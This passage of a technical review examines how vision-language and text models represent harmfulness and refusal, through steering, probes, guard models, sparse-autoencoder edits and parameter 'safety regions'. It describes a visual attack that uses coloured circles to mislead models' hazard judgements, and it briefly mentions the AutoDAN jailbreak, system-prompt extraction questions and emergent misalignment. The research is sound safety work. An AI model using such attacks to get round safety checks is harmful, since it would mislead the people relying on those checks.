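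Part of that rise follows from using cosines. If we measure the component along $\hat d$ instead, the constant cancels:

$$(h_u - \mu_{\text{neu}})^\top \hat d - (h_s - \mu_{\text{neu}})^\top \hat d = h_u^\top \hat d - h_s^\top \hat d .$$

Here $h_u$ and $h_s$ are the hidden states of an unsafe and a safe image. In the first version of the example, the two images are 1 apart on the harm axis before and after the subtraction. Their original cosines, 0.69 and 0.41, differ by only 0.28 because the second coordinate makes both vectors longer. Re-centring can put a threshold in the right place and remove the extra length that shrinks the difference between cosines, but it cannot create a difference along the refusal direction.

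MARS then steers only inputs with a positive component along the refusal direction after re-centring:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((h - \mu_{\text{neu}})^\top \hat d\big)\,\hat d, \qquad \bar h = h + \frac{r}{\|s\| + \epsilon}\, s .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The distance $r$ runs from the re-centred hidden state to the nearer of two text averages, one for accepted requests and one for refused requests. Because the formula divides $s$ by its own length, nearly every steered input moves by the full distance $r$, however small its original component was. MARS pushes an image towards refusal if the image lies further in that direction than the average coloured image, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

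### What MARS changed

The researchers chose the steering layer using text data and the coloured images, then tested five VLMs on 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images. The last column gives accuracy on MMMU, a benchmark of image-based questions from many academic subjects.

| Model | Safe images refused, before → after | Unsafe images refused, before → after | MMMU accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
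| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% → 1.3% | 18.2% → 43.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 68.1% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5% → 10.3% | 11.2% → 70.4% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 78.5% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% → 0.6% | 22.9% → 51.1% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

Refusals of unsafe images rose far more than refusals of safe ones in every model, so the direction from text must capture something that differs between the two kinds of image. Accuracy on MMMU was unaffected in four models but fell by 12.6 points in Qwen3.5, even though that model refused few of the safe images. Its accuracy on the harder MMMU-Pro fell from 35.6% to 24.5%.

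Without the re-centring step, the offset had a large effect. Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images and 97.1% of unsafe ones, and InternVL 3.5 refused 63.9% and 72.8%. AdaSteer, an earlier steering method that also relies on text data but does not correct for modality, raised refusals of unsafe images by less than five percentage points in all five models.

With MARS, the models still accepted between 21.5% and 56.7% of the unsafe images. This could be because the harm signal is weaker in images, as in the second version of the example, or because the step was too small to cause a refusal. The difference between safe and unsafe images may also be a difference in topic. Under the dataset's labels, an image can be unsafe because it shows violence or nudity, even though describing it doesn't necessarily help anyone cause harm.

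### Transfer between modalities

MARS also increased refusals of harmful videos paired with harmless prompts, although its direction came from text and its re-centring from still images. The refusal rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL and from 28.8% to 69.2% in Molmo2, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5. The test included no safe videos, so it is evidence that the direction can cause refusal in another modality, but not that it distinguishes harmful videos from safe ones.

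*V-DEAL* includes a test that does not rely on steering. Zhang and colleagues derived a refusal direction from text and image data, then used it unchanged to distinguish video requests that the models refused from the rest. The AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 across the six models, above the 95th percentile for random directions. When they compared refusals only with harmful responses, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. Since the labels described the models' responses, this shows that some of the refusal signal is shared across modalities. Some sharing is expected, because the same language-model layers produce the refusal whatever form the input takes.

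*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* looked for a signal that appears before refusal. It took the mean hidden state of openly harmful text requests that a model refused and subtracted the mean hidden state of risky image-text requests that it answered. At many layers, adding the resulting direction raised the refusal score for risky image-text requests, but it usually raised the score for harmless ones too. At a few earlier layers, such as layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 in Gemma-3-12B, the increase was much larger for the risky requests.

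This selectivity could mean that the direction strengthens recognition of harm and later layers turn that recognition into refusal. But the groups used to compute the direction differed in where the harm appeared, in wording, and in the model's response, and the test measured only refusal. A direction that made the model more sensitive to dangerous topics might have the same effect.

Guard models, also called guardrails, provide more direct evidence about harm. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, fine-tuned a model on safety labels and written explanations for text, images, video and audio. They then left one modality out of training and tested the guardrail on it. The table compares F1 on each modality when the training data included it and when it did not:

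| Modality tested | Included in training | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Image | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

The paper reports averages of 81.8 and 79.4, but these leave out audio. With all four modalities, the averages are about 77.5 and 75.8, so the drop is still small. Before any safety training, the model had an average F1 of 56.3 on the image benchmarks. Training on harm labels in other modalities therefore seems to have improved its judgement of images considerably.

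The test is easier than it looks because the modalities overlap. The guardrail's training data contains video frames even when still images are excluded, and spoken versions of written prompts even when text is excluded. The guardrail also learns to explain its decisions, so it may describe an image in words and then classify the description. Fine-tuning can also create a shared representation of harm that the original model did not have, so these results do not establish what an ordinary VLM represents.

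The direction-based studies give good evidence that refusal is shared across modalities, but the evidence that harmfulness is shared comes mainly from a model trained to judge it. To separate the two in an ordinary VLM, an experimenter could ask Zhao and colleagues' inverted question about requests with images while steering the model along a harm direction computed from text. If that direction represents harm in both modalities, the model's answer for a harmless image should change to "Certainly".

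## Harm that arises only from an image and a text together

*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of two 100-dollar bills emerging from a small black machine, with the caption "look like a million bucks". The machine could be an ordinary banknote counter and the caption is a common compliment, but together they suggest counterfeiting. An image can also make a request dangerous. In an example from *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a user asks for help planning an event and attaches a picture of an urban riot.

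Joint harm is the hardest case for a separable factor because neither the image nor the text contains the harm on its own. The theorems about image-caption pairs do not guarantee that joint harm can be identified. Subtracting a constant for modality cannot reveal it either, because the same image can be harmless with one text and harmful with another, so the model has to compute the harm from the combination. A researcher also has to check that a probe for joint harm does not rely on cues in the image or the text alone.

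### Two cues and a linear readout

Suppose that a hidden state records one cue from the image, $a$, and one from the text, $b$, along separate directions. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A linear readout computes

$$S(a,b) = w_a a + w_b b - t$$

and predicts harm when $S$ is positive.

In the first example, harm requires both cues, such as a petrol can in the picture and a stove in the instruction. The readout $a + b - 1.5$ is positive only when both are present, so it classifies all four combinations correctly. The probe's threshold combines the cues, so the hidden state needs no feature for "petrol can on a stove". A linear probe can therefore detect this kind of joint harm even if the model itself does not detect it.

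In the second example, harm requires exactly one of the two cues, as with the metal pan and plastic bowl from the discussion of *SAFE-Dict*. Let $a = 1$ for the pan and 0 for the bowl, and let $b = 1$ for the stove and 0 for the microwave:

| Image | Instruction | $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | Harmful | $a + b - 2ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl | Microwave | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Metal pan | Microwave | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
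| Plastic bowl | Stove | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Metal pan | Stove | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | 0 |

For any choice of weights and threshold,

$$S(1,0) + S(0,1) = w_a + w_b - 2t = S(0,0) + S(1,1) .$$

As with the risk scores in *SAFE-Dict*, no linear readout of $a$ and $b$ alone can therefore classify all four combinations correctly, and accuracy cannot exceed 75% if they are equally likely. If the hidden state also contains the interaction feature $ab$, the linear readout $a + b - 2ab$ classifies all four correctly. Accuracy above 75% on such data is therefore evidence that the model has combined the cues, but only if the probe is linear, because a nonlinear probe can compute $ab$ itself.

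Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, turned this idea into a test for any classifier of image-text pairs. They call a score additive if it is the sum of a score for the text and a score for the image. To find the closest additive version of a score $f$, they run the classifier on every text with every image in the test set, including pairs that do not belong together, and compute

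$$\hat f(t,v) = \operatorname{mean}_{v'} f(t,v') + \operatorname{mean}_{t'} f(t',v) - \operatorname{mean}_{t',v'} f(t',v') .$$

If the classifier is still as accurate after this replacement, its accuracy did not depend on the interaction. For the pan and the bowl, $\hat f$ is ½ for all four combinations, so the additive version cannot tell harmful combinations from harmless ones. For the petrol can, $\hat f$ is ¾ for the harmful combination and at most ¼ for the others, so a threshold can still separate them.

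Hessel and Lee checked the method on artificial data whose label depended on the product of image and text features. Two interactive classifiers were at least 99% accurate, while their additive versions were close to chance. On VQA 2.0, a question-answering dataset designed to require both inputs, switching to the additive version reduced accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%. But on seven tasks with ordinary social media posts, the additive version often did about as well as the original, so interactions between image and text often added little accuracy.

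### Four measurements in two models

Park and colleagues studied joint harm, which they call implicit toxicity, in two VLMs, Qwen3.5-9B and LlavaGuard. LlavaGuard was trained to judge whether images are safe. For each model, they reported a "controllability profile" of the four properties from their proposal: detectability, cross-modal specificity (dependence on having both the image and the text), sensitivity to intervention, and selectivity.

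For each example, they averaged the hidden states at layer 24 over all token positions. They trained one probe on this average and another on an "interaction residual", which is meant to remove whatever the image and the text contribute separately:

$$r = h(\text{pair}) - h(\text{image}) - h(\text{text}) + \mu_{\text{benign}} .$$

Here $\mu_{\text{benign}}$ is the mean for benign pairs. Both probes were small three-layer neural networks, so they could combine cues themselves. The next table gives their accuracy on a random split and on held-out groups of examples, then the average probability of implicit toxicity with one input removed. The last column is the study's rate of cross-modal specificity, which is higher when the readout depends on both inputs more often.

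| Model and readout | Random split | Held-out groups | Text only | Image only | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, hidden state | 91.3% | 33.4% | 0.870 | 0.000 | 12.5% |
| LlavaGuard, residual | 98.3% | 98.4% | 0.017 | 0.000 | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.5, hidden state | 87.7% | 88.2% | 0.824 | 0.287 | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5, residual | 63.0% | 64.2% | 0.716 | 0.600 | 21.0% |

In LlavaGuard, the probe on the ordinary hidden state fell to about three-class chance on new groups. The probe on the residual worked as well on new groups as on familiar ones, and its average probability of implicit toxicity dropped from 0.862 for the full pair to 0.017 without the image. In Qwen3.5, by contrast, the hidden state gave the accurate readout, but that readout hardly changed without the image. The residual depended somewhat more on both inputs but was much less accurate.

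### Why Qwen3.5's readout hardly depends on the image

The dataset is the likely explanation. In *MDIT-Bench* (2025), Jin, Qi and colleagues built the implicitly toxic questions by replacing the key word in prejudiced questions with a phrase such as "the person in the picture", then searching the internet for images of the missing word. For example, asking whether the person in the picture is suitable to be a leader implies a prejudice if the picture shows a woman but not if it shows a baby. Because the image search used the original word, the questions come with pictures that complete the prejudice. A probe can therefore learn from the text alone that such questions are toxic.

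The benchmark's explicitly toxic examples come from tweets, so the phrase "in the picture" also helps to separate the two toxic classes. That phrase might not separate implicit toxicity from benign inputs, but insinuating wording could. Jin and colleagues' own check also suggests that the text alone helps to identify toxicity. An earlier Qwen model, Qwen2-VL-7B, chose the non-toxic answer out of five options 67.2% of the time with the image and 59.1% without it, where guessing would give 20%.

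Other benchmarks have similar weaknesses. *VLSBench* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on text alone was enough to make VLMs reject the unsafe inputs in several widely used multimodal safety tests. HoliSafe, which labels the image, the text and their combination separately, pairs a safe request with an unsafe one about the same image. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, asked 14 open VLMs to rate these requests without the image. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.914, and seven models did better without the image than with it.

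This complicates an otherwise impressive result from *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026). Yang, Ding and colleagues trained linear detectors on two mixture-of-experts VLMs, models in which a "router" at each layer chooses a few of many subnetworks to process each token. Their detector for Qwen3-VL-30B used the router's scores at the last token of the prompt. It missed 2% of the HoliSafe requests in which the image and text are unsafe only in combination, and wrongly rejected 5.5% of the safe requests. A linear probe on the final layer's hidden states did similarly well, missing 1.5% of the unsafe requests and wrongly rejecting 9.5% of the safe ones.

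Joint harm was therefore linearly decodable on HoliSafe, but the detector may have relied on the text request. It missed 32% of jointly harmful cases when the researchers left them out of its training, and 83.4% of cases with an unsafe image and a safe text when they left those out. A detector that had learned a general harm signal covering both modalities should have missed fewer, especially where the harm is plainly visible in the image.

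A dataset can keep the request fixed and change the image so that a detector can't rely on the request. MSSBench, for example, pairs a question about camera settings for photographing moving trains with one photograph taken from above a rail yard and another taken while standing on the track. However, the unsafe photographs in this benchmark tend to be larger, and Barrios and Barrios found that a rule based only on image size labels 82.3% of them correctly. The two models that ranked the photographs best did nearly as well when all the images had the same dimensions, so those models were not relying on size. All 14 models stayed near chance on 150 pairs of simulated household scenes with identical instructions, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.60.

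A model could score perfectly with fixed requests without using any interaction between image and text, because it could learn that people on railway tracks are in danger whatever the user asks. A stricter design, suggested by the pan and bowl example, would pair each of two images with both texts and place the harmful combinations diagonally opposite each other in the two-by-two table. Neither the image nor the text alone would then predict the label, and a classifier that only adds an image score to a text score could be at most 75% accurate.

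### What the residual isolates

If images and texts contributed separately to the hidden state, so that $h(\text{pair}) = p(v) + q(t)$, then removing one input would replace its term with a constant, such as $p_0$ for no image. The residual would be

$$r = p(v) + q(t) - \big(p(v) + q_0\big) - \big(p_0 + q(t)\big) + \mu_{\text{benign}} = \mu_{\text{benign}} - p_0 - q_0 ,$$

which is the same for every example, so no probe could learn anything from it. Any information in the residual must come from a departure from additivity. But language models are nonlinear throughout, and many such departures have nothing to do with joint harm.

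Averaging over token positions can produce a nonzero residual even when the image and text do not interact. Suppose an input has 256 image tokens and 20 text tokens, and that along some direction a toxic phrase gives the text tokens an average of 1 while the image tokens stay at 0. The average is then $20/276 \approx 0.07$ for the pair, 0 for the image alone and 1 for the text alone. Leaving out the constant, the residual is $0.07 - 0 - 1 = -0.93$, compared with 0 for a text without the phrase. A probe on the residual could therefore detect a toxic phrase from the text's contribution alone. This happens if removing the image also removes its tokens from the average. Replacing the image with a blank one of the same size would avoid it.

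Saturation can also produce a large residual. If an openly harmful image and an openly harmful text each raise a harm feature to its maximum of 1, the pair also has a value of 1, and the residual is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, even though the inputs are redundant. *MultiViz* (2022) tests for interactions by looking for a nonzero mixed second derivative with respect to an image feature and a text feature. Both methods detect that the effect of one input depends on the other, but don't identify the reason.

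Part of the drop from 0.862 to 0.017 in LlavaGuard may also result from the formula itself. If the text-only state replaces the pair's state in the formula, the two text terms cancel and leave $\mu_{\text{benign}} - h(\text{image})$. The readout would then lose all information about the text, even if it had relied on the text alone. Since computing the residual takes three runs of the model, its 98.4% accuracy does not show that the pair's hidden state contains the same information.

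The averages in Hessel and Lee's method avoid some of these problems because the classifier always receives both an image and a text. Applying the same averages to hidden states would require running the model on every combination of image and text, which is a million runs for 1,000 examples, although a smaller random sample could be enough.

### Deletion, insertion and clamping

To look for features that control the signal, Park and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the averaged hidden states. They computed each feature's interaction residual and ranked the features by the residual's average size on implicitly toxic examples. A feature that responds to any combination of image and text would also rank highly, so this ranking does not isolate harm. They then trained a classifier on the autoencoder's features and edited those features in three ways.

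*Deletion* set a share of the top-ranked features to zero in implicitly toxic examples. In LlavaGuard, deleting 5% of them lowered the classifier's probability of implicit toxicity from 87.3% to zero. In Qwen3.5, deleting 5% lowered it from 88.7% to 12.3%, but deleting 20% or more raised it again, to 69.4%.

For insertion, the researchers copied feature values from implicitly toxic examples into benign ones. Copying 30% of the features raised the probability of implicit toxicity from 9.4% to 83.7% in LlavaGuard and to 86.2% in Qwen3.5.

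*Clamping* set a fixed number of top-ranked features to zero in both kinds of example. A selective edit would keep the first number for each model high and make the second low:

| Features set to zero | LlavaGuard: benign examples judged benign | LlavaGuard: implicit toxicity score | Qwen3.5: benign examples judged benign | Qwen3.5: implicit toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.6% | 88.7% |
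| 4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 80.2% | 91.9% |
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 97.1% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 86.8% |
| 32 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 5.6% | 70.5% |

All entries are average probabilities from the classifier. Removing features had a selective effect in LlavaGuard only when four to eight were removed, and it had no selective effect in Qwen3.5. The erratic changes in both models are a reason for caution. If these features encoded joint harm, removing more of them should not make every benign example look explicitly toxic at 16 features and implicitly toxic at 32.

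Interaction score was also a poor guide to which features mattered. LlavaGuard's top-ranked feature had no effect because the classifier did not use it. Zeroing only feature 1519, which ranked lower, removed the implicit signal without harming benign predictions. Removing the difference in means between implicitly toxic and benign examples did the same, although this method does not use the interaction residual.

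More fundamentally, these edits changed a classifier's inputs, not the VLM's processing. The classifier learned to predict toxicity from SAE features, so changing the features it relies on will change its prediction even if the VLM doesn't use them.

### Whether the effects reach the answers

Park and colleagues tested this in LlavaGuard by removing selected SAE directions from the hidden states at layer 24 while the model generated its answers. They used 200 HoliSafe requests whose image and text are harmful only in combination, and 200 safe requests. The rate of unsafe answers to the harmful requests fell from 95.5% to 92.0% with GPT-5.2 as the judge, and from 91.0% to 83.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither judge found any failures on the safe requests.

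These changes amount to 7 and 15 answers out of 200, whereas the edits had reduced the classifier's score from 87.3% to zero. Park and colleagues suggest that the edit during generation was weaker, that later processing may compensate for a change at one layer, and that an answer has to change considerably before a judge reclassifies it. The model may also make little use of these directions when it answers. There was no random direction for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether even the small improvement was specific to these directions.

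Yang and colleagues found a similar gap between reading and steering. They altered the routers to favour subnetworks associated with refusal, but the rate of harmful answers to jointly harmful requests fell only from 50.5% to 45.0% in Qwen3-VL and from 97.0% to 96.0% in Kimi-VL. The subnetworks they favoured were almost unrelated to the ones their accurate detector relied on, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering along the detector's own direction would work better.

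A model can also judge a scene correctly when asked about it, yet fail to mention the danger when responding to an ordinary request. Barrios and Barrios gave two small VLMs 150 MSSBench requests, each with a safe and an unsafe photograph. When asked to classify the situation, Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe photograph the higher risk score in 92.0% of pairs. When it answered the request, it mentioned a risk for 55.3% of the unsafe photographs and 45.3% of the safe ones. LFM2.5-VL-3B ranked 92.7% of pairs correctly, but its answers mentioned a risk for about a quarter of the photographs of each kind. In the railway example, both models explained shutter speeds and didn't mention the track. As in the *V-DEAL* tests with videos, the models may have recognised the danger only when asked about it.

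### Benign counterfactuals and transfer to new datasets

Saha and colleagues built a benchmark called MuPHI to test whether models respond to the combination of image and text. It contains 659 harmful and 971 benign images with overlaid captions. They made benign counterfactuals by keeping the image and replacing the caption with a positive phrase that suits the image. A model that detects the harm should judge the original harmful and the counterfactual benign.

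Across 457 pairs, the six open VLMs and GPT-5.5 changed their verdict within a pair less than half the time in almost every setting, and the best rate of judging both members of a pair correctly was 35%. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs. On 1,050 pairs from Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset, where the caption stays the same and the image changes, the best rate of getting both right was also 25%.

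Saha and colleagues had another model grade the models' written explanations for 96 examples. It judged that at least 87.5% described the image and text correctly, but only 52–76% adequately explained why the combination was harmful. In the banknote machine example, one model mentioned both the 100-dollar bills and the idiom but described the text as a humorous reference to money. Telling the open models to describe each input separately before considering how the two interact raised their average F1 on MuPHI by 17.5 points. This did not help consistently on Hateful Memes, so the gain may depend on how MuPHI's examples are made.

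Fine-tuning on harm labels gave much higher scores, but these did not carry over to other datasets. The table shows F1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on one dataset and testing on each of the four datasets. Harm-C contains memes about COVID-19, and Harm-P contains memes about politics.

| Trained on | MuPHI | Hateful Memes | Harm-C | Harm-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuPHI | 91.6 | 58.7 | 66.0 | 54.1 |
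| Hateful Memes | 74.8 | 62.1 | 58.6 | 59.1 |
| Harm-C | 74.5 | 64.7 | 76.9 | 48.9 |
| Harm-P | 78.0 | 54.1 | 55.6 | 64.2 |

Two specialised meme detectors trained on MuPHI did worse still, falling from about 90 on MuPHI to averages of 41.8 and 37.7 on the other three. One reason may be that MuPHI's harmful captions come from an existing collection of attacks on image generators, while a language model wrote the benign ones as positive phrases. A detector may therefore be able to tell the two apart by the style of the captions, though not by the images. Training a classifier on the captions alone would show how much of the 91.6 depends on style. The low transfer scores are weaker evidence that the model failed to learn about joint harm, because the other datasets also require knowledge of politics and popular culture and use different definitions of harm.

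Saha and colleagues also trained models with rewards for identifying the evidence in each input and explaining how it combines. For models not trained on Hateful Memes, this improved F1 on unfamiliar datasets over training on labels alone in all 27 comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. For models trained on Hateful Memes, it lowered F1 on unfamiliar datasets in seven of nine comparisons, possibly because the labels in Hateful Memes are inconsistent. Most of the problem remained, since the share of pairs with both members classified correctly rose by at most 3.8 points on MuPHI and 5.4 on Hateful Memes.

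### Safety judgements that follow coloured circles

MuPHI changes the harm and checks whether the verdict changes with it. Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026), in *SAVeS*, did the reverse. They left the hazard in the scene unchanged and drew coloured circles on the image. Their main tests used 67 household instructions from MSSBench, each with a safe and an unsafe scene. They told the models to check for risks before planning the task and, in some conditions, to focus on the circles. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

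| Marking | Unsafe scenes refused | Real hazard identified | Safe scenes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| Red circles | 73.1% | 28.4% | 38.8% |
| White circles | 41.8% | 19.4% | 14.9% |
| White on the relevant object, red elsewhere | 83.6% | 0.0% | 80.6% |

The model refused far more often when circles were red than when white circles marked the same places. In one unsafe scene with a knife inside a microwave, it identified the knife and refused when the circle was red, but treated a white circle as a harmless annotation and went ahead. The wording of the prompt also affected refusals. When the circles were white and the prompt told the model to focus on red ones, it refused in only 26.9% of the unsafe scenes.

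A red circle can serve as a warning, so a model that becomes more careful when it sees one is not necessarily making a mistake. The red circles also helped the model distinguish unsafe scenes from safe ones, widening the gap between its refusal rates for the two from 19 to 34 percentage points. The model's behavior in the last row is harder to defend. An automated attack covered the object relevant to the task with a white circle and put red circles on unrelated objects. The gap shrank to 3 points, and none of the refusals identified the real hazard.

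The larger Qwen3-VL-32B was more accurate on Hinojosa and colleagues' own set of 60 scenarios with more realistic images, but the attack worked there too. Refusals of safe scenes rose from 21.7% to 96.7%. The model identified the real hazard in 53.3% of the unsafe scenes, down from 63.3%, so it could still recognise danger. Refusals of unsafe scenes rose from 78.3% to 98.3%, so a test that counted only those would have scored the attack as an improvement.

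## Whether different searches find the same harm features

Most of the experiments so far searched for harmfulness once, with one dataset and one method. If harmfulness is a single identifiable factor, searches with other data, methods and models should find the same factor, apart from the ambiguity the theory allows. Disagreement would count against a single factor, though less so for steering vectors, since different vectors can have the same effect. Agreement would be only limited evidence for one, because different searches can share the same error.

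### Fifty-five kinds of harm

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, data theft and racial hate. Each probe learned to distinguish ten prompts about one kind of harm from ten Alpaca prompts, using the outputs of the attention steps in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This gave 55 weight vectors at every layer. To find out how many dimensions the vectors occupy, they stacked them into a matrix, computed its singular values $\sigma_k$, and defined the effective rank as the number of components needed to reach a share $\tau$ of the total:

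$$K = \min\left\{ m : \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m} \sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{55} \sigma_k^2} \ge \tau \right\} .$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. Qwen2-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern only at lower values of $\tau$.

The 55 directions can differ even if their effective rank is 1. Suppose that each is $w_k = u + d_k$, where the common part $u$ has length 1, the specific part $d_k$ has length 0.2, and all these parts are perpendicular to each other. The largest squared singular value is then 55.04 and the other 54 are 0.04 each. The first makes up 96% of the total, so the effective rank is 1 even though the vectors span 55 dimensions. Subtracting the average vector first raises the effective rank to 52. The specific parts may be small, but they distinguish one kind of harm from another. For example, subtracting the scams probe from the weapons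 probe cancels the common part and leaves $w_1 - w_2 = d_1 - d_2$.

The common part might not be harmfulness either. Every probe contrasted prompts from one harmful dataset with prompts from Alpaca, so $u$ contains any difference in style between the two. Shah and colleagues also listed the words that each probe scored highest in other texts. The top ten for the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 share nine words, including "the", "Halifax", "spokesman" and "precise". A detector combining all 55 probes averaged 65% accuracy on HarmBench and school mathematics problems, compared with 90% on held-out data from the original sources.

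After each probe's direction was removed from the hidden states, a new probe trained on what remained was still accurate, so at least two perpendicular directions separated the classes. Harm itself may span more than one direction, or the hidden states may encode harm and prompt style separately.

Removing the dominant direction had little effect. The share of safe answers to 100 harmful JailbreakBench prompts rose from 89% to 91%, and removing the whole span gave the same result. If the model used this direction to recognise harmful requests, removing it should have made the answers less safe. Subtracting the direction through steering had a much larger effect, cutting the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50%. Zhao and colleagues' results would suggest the opposite, since adding their harm direction made models refuse. The discrepancy might arise because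 the method that extracts the dominant direction does not fix its sign. If the sign is not the cause, the two searches seem to have found directions with different roles.

### Refusal directions for different categories

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared Gemma-2-9B-IT's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals of questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" For each category, they trained a linear classifier to separate the prompts from the same set of factual questions, and took the classifier's weights as a direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees.

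The shared comparison set could account for that much similarity. If the average hidden states of three groups form an equilateral triangle, the two differences measured from one corner have a cosine of 0.5, even if the other two groups have no special connection. The choice of method also affects which direction is found. For the harmful prompts, the difference in means and the classifier's direction had a cosine of only 0.68 (an angle of 47 degrees), although both methods were used to find the same thing in the same data. With only ten training prompts per group in a space of 3,584 dimensions, a great many directions separate the groups perfectly.

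Interventions give better evidence that the categories differ. Switching off the 250 SAE features most associated with harmful prompts lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Switching off the features associated with questions about the model lowered refusals of those questions to 35% and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%. These rates come from 10 to 20 prompts per group. In the second test, evasive answers replaced most of the lost refusals, and a judge model found little change in what the model disclosed.

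Khindkar and Povarova also added the difference in means for harmful prompts to the hidden states of questions about the model. Gemma still refused, but it used words such as "harmful" and "illegal" 10.4 times per 100 tokens, up from 2.6. With random directions, the rate was at most 2.2. Adding a direction computed from harmful prompts can thus make a model use more of the vocabulary of refusal. They also describe work by Joad and colleagues, who computed directions for eleven refusal categories in 2026. Steering along any of them caused refusal about equally well, so the directions again could not be distinguished by refusal rate. They differed mainly in how the model phrased the refusal.

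### Weights that produce harmful text

The strongest support for a single mechanism comes from a search through the model's weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (ICML 2026) uses pruning, which sets selected weights to zero. It reports that producing harmful content depends on a compact set of weights that is general across types of harm and distinct from the weights behind harmless abilities. The set is more compact in models with safety training.

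This could explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated areas. If different harms rely on the same weights, training on one will affect the others. To test this, the researchers pruned the harm-generation weights found in one narrow domain, and emergent misalignment fell substantially. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which describes the same approach, adds that models pruned before fine-tuning still learned the narrow task.

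The ICML paper also found that a model's ability to generate harmful content is dissociated from its ability to recognise and explain it. Detecting a harmful request relies on recognition, so a unified mechanism for generating harmful text does not imply a unified representation of harmful requests.

### Safety regions from ten datasets

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested convergence directly. Earlier researchers had proposed several ways to find the "safety region" of a text model, meaning the parameters responsible for its safe behaviour. Li and colleagues ran each method on ten harmful datasets and measured the overlap between the resulting regions $S_0, \dots, S_9$ by intersection over union:

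$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|} .$$

An overlap of 1 means all ten searches found exactly the same region. The researchers also used each method to find a "utility region" from harmless Alpaca prompts, removed it from every safety region, and measured the overlap again. The ranges cover the different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different thresholds.

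| Method | What it selects | IoU | IoU without the utility region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weights that most affect the loss on refusals | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weights that most affect the output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons consistently active on harmful queries | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Largest values in a small add-on trained for safety | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
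| SafeLayer | A block of consecutive layers | None found | None found |

SafeLayer's first stage gave consistent results across datasets, but Li and colleagues could not reproduce the second stage, which is meant to locate the exact layers.

The ten-way IoU can be low even when the regions share a large common core. If 80% of each region were common to all ten and the other 20% were unique to that region, the IoU would be only $0.8/(0.8 + 10 \times 0.2) = 0.29$, about the lowest value for SNIP. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would almost certainly have no weight in common, so the searches agree far more than they would by chance.

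The fall in IoU in the last column is more damaging. It means that removing the utility region took away a larger share of the intersection than of the union, so the parameters that all ten searches agree on are more likely than the rest to matter for harmless tasks too. For Wanda, this may be partly because its score depends on the size of each weight, which is the same for every dataset.

Nine of the ten datasets were also samples from a single collection, which limited their variety. For SafeNeuron in Llama-3-8B, adding the last of these samples lowered the IoU (without the utility region) by only 3.3%, whereas adding the tenth dataset, from a different source, lowered it by 23.7%. Li and colleagues also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, regions overlapped more when the datasets were closer in meaning, with correlations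 of 0.51 to 0.77, which should not happen if the regions were for harm in general. SafeNeuron's correlations were much weaker, at 0.12 to 0.28.

NLSR's low overlap may have a different cause. Its add-on changes the weights by a product of two small matrices, $BA$, and for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A) .$$

Matrices with quite different entries can therefore produce the same change to the model, so comparing their largest entries may show a disagreement where the models behave alike. More generally, IoU compares only the locations of parameters, so two regions with little overlap could still have the same function.

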